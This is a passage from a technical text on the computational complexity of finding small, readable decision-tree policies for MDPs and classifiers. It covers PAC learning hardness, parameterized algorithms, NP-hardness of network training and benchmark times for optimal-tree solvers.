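So far the input has listed every state, but few people describe large environments this way. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) gives the example of ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. A few lines describe this environment completely, whereas a full list of transition probabilities has 10 × 2^20 entries, about ten million. An environment with 30 yes/no variables has about a billion states.

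Even when the environment is fully known, a decision tree can represent an optimal policy much more compactly than a table. *1–2–3–Go!* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes an MDP made of k + 1 blocks, where each state is a block number and a position within the block. A table for the optimal policy has 2k + 3 rows, which is over two million if k is a million. A tree needs only one test, whether the position is greater than 0, regardless of k.

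For compact descriptions like these, Littman and colleagues found that limiting the policy's size makes the problem easier. Deciding whether some policy, of any size, reaches a goal with a given probability is EXPTIME-complete. If the policy must be a plan with loops that is no larger than the description, the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE lies within EXPTIME, and most researchers believe it is larger than P, though nobody has proved this.

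The size limit helps because a short policy fits in memory. An algorithm can evaluate all short policies one at a time, reusing the same polynomial amount of memory. An unrestricted policy may be exponentially long, and Littman and colleagues conclude that the general problem is EXP-hard only because some environments require such long policies.

They apply this to planners by Boutilier and colleagues that write policies as decision trees. One planner computes an optimal tree, which is an EXP-complete problem. A later version keeps the trees small and accepts an approximately optimal policy. Its problem is PSPACE-complete, by an extension of the theorem on plans with loops.

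This does not make the compact problem easier than the NP-complete one for listed states. Evaluating even one short plan with loops is PSPACE-complete in the compact case, whereas with listed states it requires solving one linear system. Liberatore also points out that complexity depends on the length of the input. A problem can look easy for listed states merely because the list is exponentially longer than the compact description, and an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the length of the list may still be too slow to use.

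A limit on the number of time steps also affects how hard the problem is. Liberatore shows that if this limit is at most polynomial in the length of the description, deciding whether some policy of limited size earns a given average reward is NP^PP-complete. Problems in NP^PP can be solved by guessing an answer and checking it, as in NP, but the check can require counting. A typical example is deciding whether some setting of the first few variables in a formula makes it true for at least half the settings of the rest. The guess corresponds to the policy, and the counting to computing its average reward over random outcomes. NP^PP contains NP and lies within PSPACE. Without the limit on policy size, the problem is PSPACE-hard.

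### Optimal policies with no short form

A depth limit of 2 excluded the optimal policy in the maze, and in some environments even a high limit excludes it. Liberatore proved that, if a widely believed conjecture about complexity classes holds, some compactly described MDPs have no optimal policy of polynomial size. He writes policies as circuits, networks of "and", "or" and "not" operations. A tree of yes/no questions can be converted into a circuit of similar size, so these MDPs have no optimal tree of polynomial size either.

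In his construction, the environment first generates a random logical formula with n variables. The agent bets on whether some setting of the variables makes the formula true, and the environment then draws a random setting. A bet on "no" always earns a reward of 2. A bet on "yes" earns 2^(n+1) if the random setting makes the formula true and 1 if it doesn't. If no setting works, "yes" always earns 1. If one of the 1,024 settings of ten variables works, "yes" earns (1,023 + 2,048) / 1,024 on average, or about 3. The optimal policy therefore bets "yes" exactly when some setting makes the formula true. A short optimal policy would be a small circuit that solves satisfiability for every formula of that length, and most researchers think no such circuit exists.

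### The results by type of environment

The table gives the complexity of deciding whether a policy reaches a given return or probability of success. A horizon is short if the number of time steps is at most polynomial in the length of the description. Every size limit is part of the input.

| How the environment is given | What is restricted | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| List of states | Nothing | P-complete (among the hardest problems in P) |
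| List of states | Number of questions or depth of the tree | NP-complete, even with one decision |
| List of states, one decision | Questions fixed, one action to choose per leaf | In P |
| List of states, several decisions | Questions fixed, one action to choose per leaf | NP-complete |
| List of states | No questions, one fixed action | In P |
| List of states | No questions, one fixed random mix of actions | NP-hard and in PSPACE, not known to be in NP |
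| List of states, partially observed, short horizon | Nothing | PSPACE-complete |
| List of states, partially observed, unlimited horizon | Nothing | Undecidable |
| List of states, partially observed | Size of the plan | NP-complete |
| Variables, unlimited horizon | Nothing | EXP-complete |
| Variables, unlimited horizon | Size of the plan or tree | PSPACE-complete |
| Variables, short horizon | Nothing | PSPACE-hard |
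| Variables, short horizon | Size of the policy | NP^PP-complete |

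## How hard it is to learn a small policy from examples or from a trained network

The results so far assume that the input includes every transition probability and reward. Someone who wants a small policy often starts instead with, for example, a log of an expert's decisions or a trained network that gives an action for any state. Finding a small policy that makes the same decisions is a classification problem, with states as inputs and actions as labels. Since the 1980s, theorists have studied how hard it is to learn small decision trees in this setting.

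### Probably approximately correct learning

The usual model is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, describes it as follows. An unknown rule f assigns 0 or 1 to each input x, and the inputs come from an unknown distribution D. The learner receives labeled examples (x, f(x)) and returns a rule h, called the hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis must satisfy

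Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

The error ε allows for rare inputs that never appear among the examples, and δ allows for an unlucky sample. The learner must succeed for every f in a given class, such as all rules that a tree of size s can express, and for every distribution D unless stated otherwise. In the workshop, x is the machine's model and wear, f(x) is the network's decision to run or service it, and D describes how often each state occurs.

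Small trees need few examples. Suppose N trees fit within the size limit and one of them always agrees with f. A tree that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The probability that any such tree fits all the examples is therefore less than N e^(−εm), and this is at most δ if

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With ε and δ both 5%, about 390 examples are enough for the 16 million trees of depth 2 counted earlier, and about 1,600 for the 4.6 × 10^33 trees of depth 4. Any tree within the limit that fits all of these examples will do, so the hard part is finding one. Koch and colleagues describe a simple exact method based on dynamic programming, which solves small subproblems and combines their solutions. With n yes/no variables, it takes 2^O(n) steps, where the exponent is at most a constant times n.

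### Proper and improper learning

A proper learner must return a hypothesis of the same form as the rules it is learning, while an improper learner may return any hypothesis that is quick to evaluate. Without the speed requirement, a learner could return its examples unprocessed and put off all the computation until prediction time.

Requiring a readable policy is, in formal terms, requiring proper learning. A proper learner of size-s trees must return a size-s tree, while an improper one can return a neural network. If improper learning is easy in some setting but proper learning is hard, the difficulty comes from the required form. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that the hardness of proper learning does not by itself imply that improper learning is hard.

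For example, a checklist might tell the workshop to service a machine if it shows at least three of the warning signs on a list. Each possible sign has a weight of 1 if it is on the list and 0 otherwise. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Pitt and Valiant that no polynomial-time algorithm properly learns such checklists unless RP = NP. RP is the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of missing a "yes", and most researchers believe it is smaller than NP. If the learner may give the signs any numerical weights, the problem is easy because linear programming can find weights that fit the examples.

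### Why queries do not make small trees easy to find

The set cover reduction shows that proper learning of trees from random examples is hard. With a trained network, the learner can also ask for the network's action in any state it chooses. Learning theorists call this a membership query.

The set cover reduction no longer works if the learner can make queries. In the earlier example, the sets A and B together covered every element, so the target rule was "accept if A or B". A learner could query the three inputs in which exactly one variable is 1. The answers would be "accept" for A, "accept" for B and "reject" for C, which reveals the cover. To answer these queries, whoever sets the problem would also have to know the cover, which is hard to find.

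Koch and colleagues therefore needed a target rule that is easy to evaluate but hard to write as a small tree. They started from vertex cover, the problem of posting wardens at junctions, and gave each junction a variable that is either 0 or 1. Their rule, called the edge indicator function, gives 1 if exactly two variables are 1 and a street joins those two junctions, and 0 otherwise. Anyone with a street map can evaluate it without knowing where the wardens should go.

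Any tree that computes this rule contains a solution to the warden problem. As in the set cover reduction, the junctions on the path of "no" answers must cover every street, because the input for an uncovered street would reach the same leaf as the all-zero input and wrongly get 0. The tree also needs at least one further question for each street, because once one end is known to be 1, the correct output still depends on the other end.

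With three junctions in a row and two streets, a warden at the middle junction is enough. A tree that starts with the middle junction can reject at once if the answer is "no", and otherwise checks that exactly one outer junction is 1. This tree has four questions, while a tree that starts with an outer junction needs at least five.

In general, a network with n junctions, m streets and a cover of size k has a tree with at most k + m + mn questions. If every cover has at least k′ junctions, every tree has at least k′ + m questions. The term mn comes from checking that all the other variables are 0, and it is so large that the size of the cover can't be determined from the size of the tree. Suppose a network has 1,000 junctions and 1,500 streets, and the problem is to tell whether 600 wardens are enough or at least 660 are necessary. In the first case some tree has at most about 1.5 million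 questions, and in the second every tree has at least 2,160, so a tree with a size between these bounds could occur in either case.

Koch and colleagues solve this with an enlarged rule that multiplies the terms k + m and k′ + m by a chosen number but leaves mn unchanged. If the number is 100,000, the smallest tree has at most 211.5 million questions in the first case and at least 216 million in the second. A learner that always found the smallest tree could distinguish the two cases.

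This argument covers only trees that are always right, but a PAC learner may make errors. If all inputs are equally likely, allowing errors can make the problem trivial. With 30 junctions and 45 streets, the basic rule gives 1 on only 45 of about a billion inputs, so a tree that asks no questions and always gives 0 is right on almost all of them. Koch and colleagues therefore identify a small set of inputs that accounts for the tree's size and use a distribution concentrated on that set. They also prove that it remains hard to find wardens who cover nearly all the streets, which corresponds to finding a tree that is right on nearly all of these inputs.

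Their theorem states that, for some constant ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a size-s tree with error at most ε unless RP = NP. This holds even when a size-s tree with no error exists and the learner can use both queries and random examples. Earlier hardness results covered only learning from random examples, and applied only when the permitted error shrank as the problem grew. The theorem does not give a usable value for ε, so it doesn't settle whether a fast algorithm could achieve an error of, say, 5%.

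It also leaves a gap between the lower and upper bounds on running time, because the reduction turns a satisfiability problem with n variables into a learning problem with about n² variables. If satisfiability takes exponential time, learning a tree on n variables takes at least roughly 2^√n steps, while the dynamic program takes 2^O(n). Koch and colleagues leave open whether a more efficient reduction exists.

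### Compressing a policy one already has

The theorem still holds if the learner receives a full description of the target rule and the distribution, even if that description is itself a decision tree. Unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time method can always reduce a correct tree with 10,000 questions to an equivalent one with 100, even when such a tree is known to exist. The same is true if the small tree only has to agree with the large one on a short list of inputs.

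So the difficulty remains even when the right actions are known, and a better network, more expert decisions or unlimited access to the teacher doesn't remove it. A neural network is usually a less convenient starting point than a tree, because there may be no small tree that matches it exactly. In this situation, which theorists call the agnostic setting, the learner has to do nearly as well as the best tree of size s, however good that tree is. The agnostic problem is at least as hard as the problem in which a perfect small tree exists, because it includes that case.

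### Faster algorithms for weaker demands

The theorem applies to a learner that must return a tree of size s and succeed under every distribution. Faster algorithms exist for learners that don't have to meet both requirements. In the table, each target is a rule that some tree of size s can express, and the running times are for a fixed error.

| What the algorithm returns | Access to the target | Distribution | Running time |
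|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of size s | Random examples | Any | 2^O(n) |
| Tree of size up to n^O(log s) | Random examples | Any | n^O(log s) |
| Tree of size s | Queries | Uniform | poly(n) · s^O(log log s) |
| Formula with three layers of "and" and "or" | Queries | Any | Polynomial |
| Sign of a polynomial | Queries | Uniform | Polynomial |

The three-layer formulas come from Bshouty (1993), *Exact Learning via the Monotone Theory*. With queries and an arbitrary distribution, an algorithm can find such a formula in polynomial time, but finding a tree of size s is NP-hard, so the difficulty comes from requiring the result to be a tree. The last row describes an algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour. It codes each variable as 1 or −1, multiplies some variables together, adds up many such products with numerical weights and decides by the sign of the total. A computer evaluates this quickly, but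 a person checking one decision would have to work through the whole sum.

A list of conditions may be as easy for a person to follow as a tree, and some targets allow such a list to be learned efficiently. Suppose the target is monotone, meaning that changing a variable from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from 1 to 0. Koch and colleagues note that Valiant's original query algorithm then returns a list of at most s conditions in polynomial time. Each condition requires certain variables to be 1, and the answer is 1 if any condition holds. Proper learning of trees can therefore be a stricter demand than readability. This result depends on the target being monotone, because a 2006 theorem by Feldman shows that learning general lists of this kind is NP-hard even with queries.

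If the output must be a tree but can be large, a much older algorithm applies. *Learning decision trees from random examples* (Ehrenfeucht and Haussler, 1989) measures a tree by its rank. A single leaf has rank 0. Any other tree has the higher rank of the two subtrees below its first question, or one more than that if their ranks are equal. A full tree of depth 4 has rank 4, but a list of the form "if A then stop, else if B then go, else ..." has rank 1 however long it is. A tree with s leaves has rank at most log₂ s.

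If a tree of rank r fits the examples, at least one of the two subtrees below its first question has rank at most r − 1. The algorithm therefore tries variables until it finds one for which a tree of rank r − 1 fits the examples on one side, then searches for a tree of rank r that fits the examples on the other side. It never has to undo this choice, because a tree that fits all the examples also fits any subset of them.

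The method limits the rank of the tree it outputs but not the tree's size. With 100 variables, a target with 16 leaves has rank at most 4, but a tree of rank 4 can have about four million leaves, too many for a reader to follow. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler listed producing smaller trees as their first open problem, and Koch and colleagues report that there has been no progress on it for random examples since 1989.

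### Assuming that all inputs are equally likely

The fastest known algorithm that returns a tree of size s assumes a uniform distribution. *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) built it from a greedy method that *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) analyzed. The greedy method puts the most influential variable at the top of the tree and repeats the process on each side. A variable's influence is the probability that setting it at random changes the answer. For some targets of size s, the tree this method builds must grow to about s^(log s) before it is better than a guess.

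Blanc and colleagues consider several influential variables at each point instead of only the most influential one. They prove that any tree of size s can be pruned until every remaining question has influence at least τ, while adding at most τ log₂ s to the error. The influences of all the variables in such a tree add up to at most log₂ s, so at most (log₂ s)/τ variables can have influence τ or more. For 16 leaves and an added error of 10%, τ is 0.025 and the limit is 160 variables, even if the input has many thousands. The search tries only these variables at each question. For trees of polynomial size, it runs in n^O(log log n) time, which is slightly more than polynomial, compared with n^O(log n) for the earlier methods. A version of the algorithm also works in the agnostic setting, so the teacher doesn't have to match any small tree exactly.

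The algorithm depends on queries. In a note titled *Open Problem* (2022), Blanc and colleagues restate the remaining problem, which is to find a fully polynomial algorithm. They explain that an equally fast method using only random examples would also solve the well-known open problem of finding which few of many variables a rule depends on. A network that can be queried is therefore more useful to a learner than a log of past decisions.

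The uniform distribution is a strong assumption for policies. The robot in the maze rarely enters some cells, and the variables that describe a car, such as speed and distance to the next bend, depend on each other. An algorithm that weights all combinations equally can use its few questions on states that never occur. Researchers have begun to relax the assumption. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) analyzes greedy methods when the variables are independent but not uniform. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) gives an algorithm that first tests whether the data look uniform and guarantees a good tree only if they pass. It runs in time (n/ε)^O(log(s/ε)), slower than the algorithm of Blanc and colleagues.

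### Slightly larger trees and additional examples

Finding a tree at most twice as large as the smallest one is also hard. In *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) proved that for any constant C, it is NP-hard to find a tree of size at most C · s, where s is the size of the smallest tree. This holds even if the learner can make queries and the tree is allowed a small constant error.

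The proof begins with rules for which it is hard to tell whether the smallest tree has size s or (1 + δ)s, for a small constant δ. It then combines r independent copies of such a rule into one that outputs 1 when an odd number of the copies output 1. A tree for the combined rule must evaluate every copy in turn, so its size is about s^r, and the gap grows from 1 + δ to (1 + δ)^r. If δ is 1%, the gap reaches a factor of 2 with 70 copies and a factor of 10 with 232. The permitted error shrinks as C grows, so the theorem does not exclude a fast algorithm that returns somewhat larger trees with a substantial error rate.

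When an algorithm learns only from random examples, stronger assumptions about complexity imply that no fast algorithm can guarantee trees much smaller than the very large ones of Ehrenfeucht and Haussler. Koch and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that this is also true when the algorithm can make queries.

In some problems, more examples can reduce the computation needed to learn a rule. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* constructs a class of rules in which each rule encodes the solution to a logical formula. A useful example contains the formula and a position, and its label is the bit at that position in the encoded solution. One such example determines the whole rule, but the learner has to solve the formula to find it. After a number of examples proportional to n, the learner has seen most of the encoded bits and can reconstruct the rest without solving the formula.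 If satisfiability takes exponential time even for randomized algorithms, reducing the number of examples by a constant factor raises the running time from linear to exponential.

This lower bound also applies to improper learners, so letting the learner output an unreadable hypothesis would not avoid it. The class is artificial, and nobody has shown that policies for driving or maintenance behave the same way. Still, the result shows that the computation needed for learning can depend on the amount of data available as well as the form of the output.

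### From trees to programs

For programs, the corresponding problem is to decide whether some program of at most s symbols, running within a given time, produces the right output for every example in a list. Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that this problem is NP-hard under randomized reductions. Ker-I Ko had asked whether it was NP-hard in 1991 and shown that the question could not be resolved using a large family of standard proof techniques.

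Hirahara's proof can be illustrated with a secret bit shared among three people, Ann, Bob and Cem. The secret is split into two random bits that are equal if it is 0 and different if it is 1. Ann gets the first bit, Cem gets the second, and Bob gets both. Bob can recover the secret alone, while Ann and Cem have to combine their bits. Each person has a key of 10,000 random bits that encrypts their share. An example consists of all the encrypted shares, and its label is the secret.

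A program that predicts the label must contain enough keys to recover the secret. Random keys can't be compressed, so a program that uses Bob's key has about 10,000 bits and one that uses Ann's and Cem's has about 20,000, though both predict every example correctly. With many people and complicated rules about which groups can recover the secret, finding the smallest group that can do so is NP-hard, even approximately, and so is finding the shortest program.

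Finding some correct program is easy. The encryption is linear, so the label depends only on whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1, and Gaussian elimination finds a set of bits that fits the examples. It does not determine whether a much shorter program would also fit them. By Hirahara's theorem, it is NP-hard to distinguish the case where some program of size s is always right from the case where every program up to a certain factor longer does hardly better than chance. The factor grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any fixed power of n.

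Goldberg and Kabanets (2025), in *Witness Encryption and NP-Hardness of Learning*, proved a similar result for agnostic learning of Boolean circuits, with the same kind of factor. They also proved that agnostic learning is hard for programs that can jump directly to any part of their input, even if the learner may return an unreadable program that is polynomially longer and slower than the best one. However, this proof relies on inputs too long for the program to read in full in the time it has, unlike the inputs in most control tasks. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) extends this work to monotone formulas, which are hard to learn even when the learner may return a monotone circuit, a more compact form.

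### From classification to policies

The hardness theorems apply to policies because classification is a special case of reinforcement learning. As in the set cover MDP, each input becomes the starting state of a one-decision episode, with a reward of 1 for the right label, so a policy's return is its accuracy. With two actions, the learner can infer the right label from the reward, so an episode provides the same information as a labeled example. If a simulator can start in any chosen state, an episode provides the same information as a query. An algorithm that could always find a good small policy would therefore solve the classification problem.

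This strengthens the earlier result for known environments, which ruled out only exact methods. The distribution in the 2023 theorem covers polynomially many inputs, and the theorem holds even when the learner knows the rule and the distribution. So there are fully listed, one-decision MDPs in which some tree of size s earns a return of 1, but no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a tree of that size that earns at least 1 − ε unless RP = NP.

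The faster algorithms do not carry over in the same way, because a method for a special case need not solve the general problem. They assume a fixed distribution of inputs and a correct label for each input, but a policy that makes several decisions affects which states it reaches. Policies in the workshop that agreed equally well with the best one had very different returns, so guaranteeing 95% agreement with a teacher does not ensure that the copy will earn a similar return when it takes control.

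The fact that learning trees is hard in general also does not prove that a particular driving or maintenance task is hard. The proofs use states that encode street networks or encrypted secrets, and a real task may have a structure that makes the search easier. Similarly, Hirahara's theorem concerns programs in a general programming language, and the language for a racing controller may be too limited to express the programs in his proof.

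## What the hardness results say about computing cost, and what they do not

An NP-hardness theorem shows only that, if P ≠ NP, no algorithm can solve every case of a problem in polynomial time. It does not provide the estimate in hours that someone with a computing budget needs.

### Why no single environment is NP-hard

NP-hardness is a property of a problem with infinitely many cases, such as finding the best tree of size k for any MDP and any k, so a single environment cannot be NP-hard. For the workshop, a program that prints "service if wear ≥ 3" solves the one-question problem immediately. A similar program exists for every other environment, but someone has to find the answer before writing the program. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time algorithm fails in some environments, but the hardness result doesn't show which ones or how common they are, and they could be as rare as one in a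 trillion.

The condition P ≠ NP matters less for a computing budget, because a proof that P = NP would not make existing algorithms any faster.

### Growth rates and the exponential time hypothesis

The assumption that P ≠ NP rules out polynomial-time algorithms for NP-hard problems, but the running times it still allows differ enormously. An algorithm that takes n^(log₂ n) steps is slower than any polynomial one for large n, but at n = 100 it needs about 2 × 10^13 steps, which a computer that does a billion steps per second finishes in about five hours. At the same n, an algorithm that takes 2^n steps would need about 40 trillion years on that computer.

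The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is the stronger assumption that no algorithm solves satisfiability with n variables, and three variables per clause, in 2^o(n) steps. The exponent therefore has to grow in proportion to n. Under ETH, faster hardware helps very little. If a search takes 2^n steps, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time.

*The Influence of Dimensions on the Complexity of Computing Decision Trees* (Kobourov, Löffler and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm for finding the smallest tree that fits n labeled examples with d numerical variables. The algorithm divides the space of inputs into boxes. The smallest tree for a box consists of one cut and the smallest trees for the two boxes that the cut produces, so the algorithm starts with the smallest boxes and works up to larger ones. It takes on the order of d · n^(2d+1)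 steps. The paper also proves that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can reduce the exponent of n much below d / log d.

At a billion steps per second, ignoring constant factors, this algorithm takes about three weeks on 1,000 examples with two variables and over a hundred billion years with four. The running time is polynomial in n for any fixed d. If each of the four variables takes only ten different values, however, the algorithm has far fewer boxes to consider and needs about seven minutes. Rounding sensor readings before the search can therefore save more time than buying faster hardware, but it excludes some thresholds.

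The ETH helps predict how computing time grows with problem size, but not how long a problem of a given size will take. It does not specify the constant in the exponent, and a reduction can weaken the bound further. For 100 variables, the lower bound of roughly 2^√n steps from Koch and colleagues' theorem is only about a thousand steps, while the best known exact algorithm may need on the order of 2^100.

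### Trying every tree of a fixed depth

The hardness proofs let the size limit grow with the problem. If tree depth is instead fixed at three levels, the number of candidate trees grows only as the seventh power of the number of possible questions. A computer can try them all in polynomial time if the input lists every state, so this version is not NP-hard unless P = NP.

A seventh power is still expensive, because doubling the number of questions multiplies the work by 128. Classification allows a much faster search. Once the first question is fixed, the best subtree for the examples on one side doesn't depend on what the tree does on the other side. Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, count the resulting subproblems, each of which consists of the questions asked so far and their answers. With q yes/no features and depth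 D, there are at most

Σ C(q, j) · 2^j, summed over j from 0 to D,

where C(q, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the q features. For a fixed depth this grows as q^D. With 40 features and depth 4 it comes to about 1.5 million, compared with the 4.6 × 10^33 trees that a search without this shortcut would face for 40 questions and four actions.

This shortcut doesn't work for policies that make several decisions, because the actions in one subtree affect how often the agent reaches the states in the other. Trying every tree still takes polynomial time at a fixed depth, but with the larger exponent.

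The search also doesn't get steadily harder as the size limit tightens. In a fully listed MDP, the problem is easy if the tree may contain no tests, and also if it may have a leaf for every state and its tests can tell all states apart. The hard cases lie between these extremes, where the limit allows too many trees to try but rules out the unrestricted optimum.

### Which properties of the data make the search feasible

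An algorithm that runs in polynomial time for every fixed tree size s could take n^s steps or 2^s · n steps on an input of size n. For s = 10 and n = 1,000, the first is 10^30 steps and the second is about a million. Parameterized complexity distinguishes these cases by measuring running time in terms of both the input size and a second number, called the parameter, which here is s. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in a running time where the parameter affects only a separate factor, such as 2^s, and not the exponent of n.

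Ordyniak and Szeider (2021), in *Parameterized Complexity of Small Decision Tree Learning*, gave the first such analysis for trees that fit every example. They showed that with tree size s as the only parameter, the problem is W[2]-hard even for yes/no features, which is strong evidence that s has to appear in the exponent of n. The same holds when depth is the only parameter. Their proof is essentially the set cover reduction with the roles of sets and elements exchanged.

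A second parameter, the maximum difference δ, is the largest number of features in which two examples with different labels differ. A tree that fits the data has to separate every such pair, so it must test at least one of the features in which the pair differs. An algorithm can therefore pick a pair, try each of the at most δ features that separate it, and repeat with a pair that the chosen features do not separate. This gives at most δ^s sets of s features. In a benchmark dataset called Shuttle, with 14,500 examples and 692 yes/no features, δ is only 18. For three features, this gives at most 5,832 sets, out of about 55 million possible sets. The smallest tree may also use features outside these sets, which requires a further search.

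Ordyniak and Szeider also needed a limit on the number of values per feature. Eiben, Ordyniak and colleagues removed that requirement in *Learning Small Decision Trees with Large Domain*. They also examined a shortcut that first finds the smallest sufficient set of features and then builds a tree from those features alone. With yes/no features, the resulting tree can be exponentially larger than the smallest possible one, and with unlimited numerical values it can be larger by any factor.

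These algorithms require a perfect fit, while most users accept some errors. *Learning Small Decision Trees with Few Outliers* (Gahlawat and Zehavi, 2025) lets the tree misclassify up to t examples. The hard cases of Ordyniak and Szeider become trivial if one error is allowed, because they contain only one positive example, and a tree that always answers "negative" misclassifies only that one. In general, though, allowing errors makes the problem harder. The tree no longer has to separate every pair of examples with different labels, so it doesn't necessarily test one of the δ features on which a pair differs. Gahlawat and Zehavi recovered a fixed-parameter algorithm only by treating t as a further parameter. This helps when t is as small as three, but not when users accept a 5% error rate, which is 725 examples in the Shuttle dataset.

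| Quantities that are small | Is finding a small tree fixed-parameter tractable? |
|---|---|
| Tree size | Probably not, though polynomial for each fixed size |
| Maximum difference δ | No, NP-hard even for δ = 2 |
| Tree size and δ | Yes, if the tree must fit every example |
| Tree size and δ, with errors permitted | Probably not |
| Tree size, δ and number of errors | Yes |
| Number of variables | Probably not, though polynomial for each fixed number |
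| Tree size and number of variables | Yes |

The hardness results depend on standard assumptions about complexity classes. *A general theoretical framework for learning smallest interpretable models*, by Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, extends the approach to other readable forms, including lists of rules and decision diagrams.

A fixed-parameter tractable problem can still take a huge amount of computation, because the factor that depends on the parameters can be huge. The solver *Witty* (2024) builds on an algorithm with a bound of (6δDs)^s · sn steps, where D is the largest number of values of any feature. For Shuttle, the bound is about 10^13 steps for a tree with three questions and 4 × 10^23 for one with six. A solver can take far fewer steps than its bound, but nobody can guarantee that in advance.

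Starting from an existing tree doesn't avoid the difficulty either. *Improving Decision Trees through the Lens of Parameterized Local Search* (Harviainen, Sommer and Sorge, 2025) studies how to reduce a tree's errors with a fixed number of changes, such as moving a threshold, a problem that is also NP-complete in general. The paper's algorithm is practical in principle when there are few variables and few values per variable. The main factor in its running time is (D + 1)^(2d), where d is the number of variables and D is the number of values per variable. For four variables with ten values each, that factor is about 214 million.

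### Neural networks are also NP-hard to train

Training a neural network to fit its data perfectly is also NP-hard. Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make a network of only three units, two hidden and one output, fit every example. Each unit in their network compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. Yet people routinely train networks with millions of weights, so NP-hardness alone cannot explain why a readable policy should take more computation to find than a network.

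Blum and Rivest fixed the number of units, but someone training a network can use more. Suppose there are 1,000 examples with different inputs. A network with 1,000 hidden units can use random weights and thresholds in its hidden layer, leaving only 1,000 output weights to choose. Fitting the examples then means solving 1,000 linear equations, which almost always have a solution if the hidden units use a smooth response function such as the hyperbolic tangent. A computer can find it within about a billion steps.

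Large trees are also easy to fit. A computer can quickly build a tree with one leaf per example, and that tree fits any data in which equal inputs have equal labels. The limit on size makes the problem hard, for a network as much as for a tree. But a policy must stay small to be readable, so a person who wants a readable policy can't keep enlarging it until an easy method works.

Research on overparameterized networks, which have more units than the task requires, partly supports this reply. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2018) used one small network to generate data and trained a second network of the same size on it. They trained it with gradient descent, the usual method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Training often got stuck at a poor solution even though a perfect one existed. It got stuck much less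 often when the second network had slightly more units than the first.

Du, Zhai and colleagues (2019) proved in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that gradient descent fits all n examples if the hidden layer is wide enough. The width their theorem requires grows as n^6, which for 1,000 examples is on the order of 10^18 units, far more than anyone uses.

Fitting examples is only part of learning a policy. A network that reproduces 1,000 recorded actions may act badly in other states, and adding units does not help an agent that has never received a reward. Some rules are hard to learn even when the learner may return a hypothesis of any form. A size limit does add a difficulty, but that doesn't establish that networks always take little compute to train, or how large the difference is on a particular task.

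### How much faster optimal-tree solvers have become

Classification trees show how far algorithms can improve on a problem that remains NP-hard. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) dates the first methods based on integer programming to 2017. An integer program is a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Once the task is written in this form, a general-purpose solver can search for the best tree. In 2025, these methods and similar ones based on satisfiability still scaled poorly beyond a few thousand examples or a tree depth of three.

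Specialized solvers store the answers to subproblems and use bounds to skip candidates. Suppose the best tree so far makes 30 errors, and the best tree that starts with a particular threshold makes 50. Moving that threshold past 20 examples can remove at most 20 errors, so the solver can skip every threshold within that distance. Using such bounds, the ConTree solver of Brita and colleagues finds optimal trees of depth four directly from numerical data. A 2022 solver for such data needed several hours at depth three on some datasets.

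Tu and Fan (2026), in *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees*, ran old and new solvers on the same desktop computer. They used 11 datasets with 1,372 to 786,363 examples and 27 to 315 yes/no features, and stopped each run after about 600 seconds. The table gives the mean running time and, in brackets, the number of datasets for which the solver proved its tree optimal.

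| Solver | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BendersOCT, an improved integer program | 558 s (1) | 601 s (0) | 602 s (0) | 602 s (0) |
| DL8.5 (2020) | 2.0 s (11) | 127 s (9) | 413 s (4) | 503 s (2) |
| MurTree (2022) | 2.2 s (11) | 12 s (11) | 161 s (9) | 438 s (4) |
| STreeD (2023) | 2.2 s (11) | 4.8 s (11) | 134 s (10) | 381 s (5) |
| JT-CG (2026) | 0.07 s (11) | 0.4 s (11) | 21 s (11) | 161 s (9) |

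Tu and Fan's own solver, JT-CG, used a graphics processor for most of the deeper trees, so part of its lead may come from hardware. The gap between the integer program and the other solvers is too large for hardware to explain, since at depth 2 even DL8.5 proved all 11 trees optimal in about two seconds on average. One reason for the gap is that the integer program grows with the number of examples, whereas the size of Tu and Fan's formulation depends on the tree's depth and the numbers of features and classes. *Recursive Pricing and Incumbent Subtree Column Generation for Solving Optimal Classification Trees* (2026) reports a similar gap. Its solver took about 190 seconds to find an optimal tree of depth 5 for a dataset on thoracic surgery, while no integer-programming method in the comparison proved optimality within an hour.

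Depth still affects running time the most. JT-CG's mean time rises by a factor of about 2,300 between depths 2 and 5, and the true factor is higher because the time limit cut off the slowest runs. The number of features also has a large effect. JT-CG solved a dataset with 245,057 examples and 27 features at every depth, but at depth 5 it did not solve one with 101,766 examples and 315 features.

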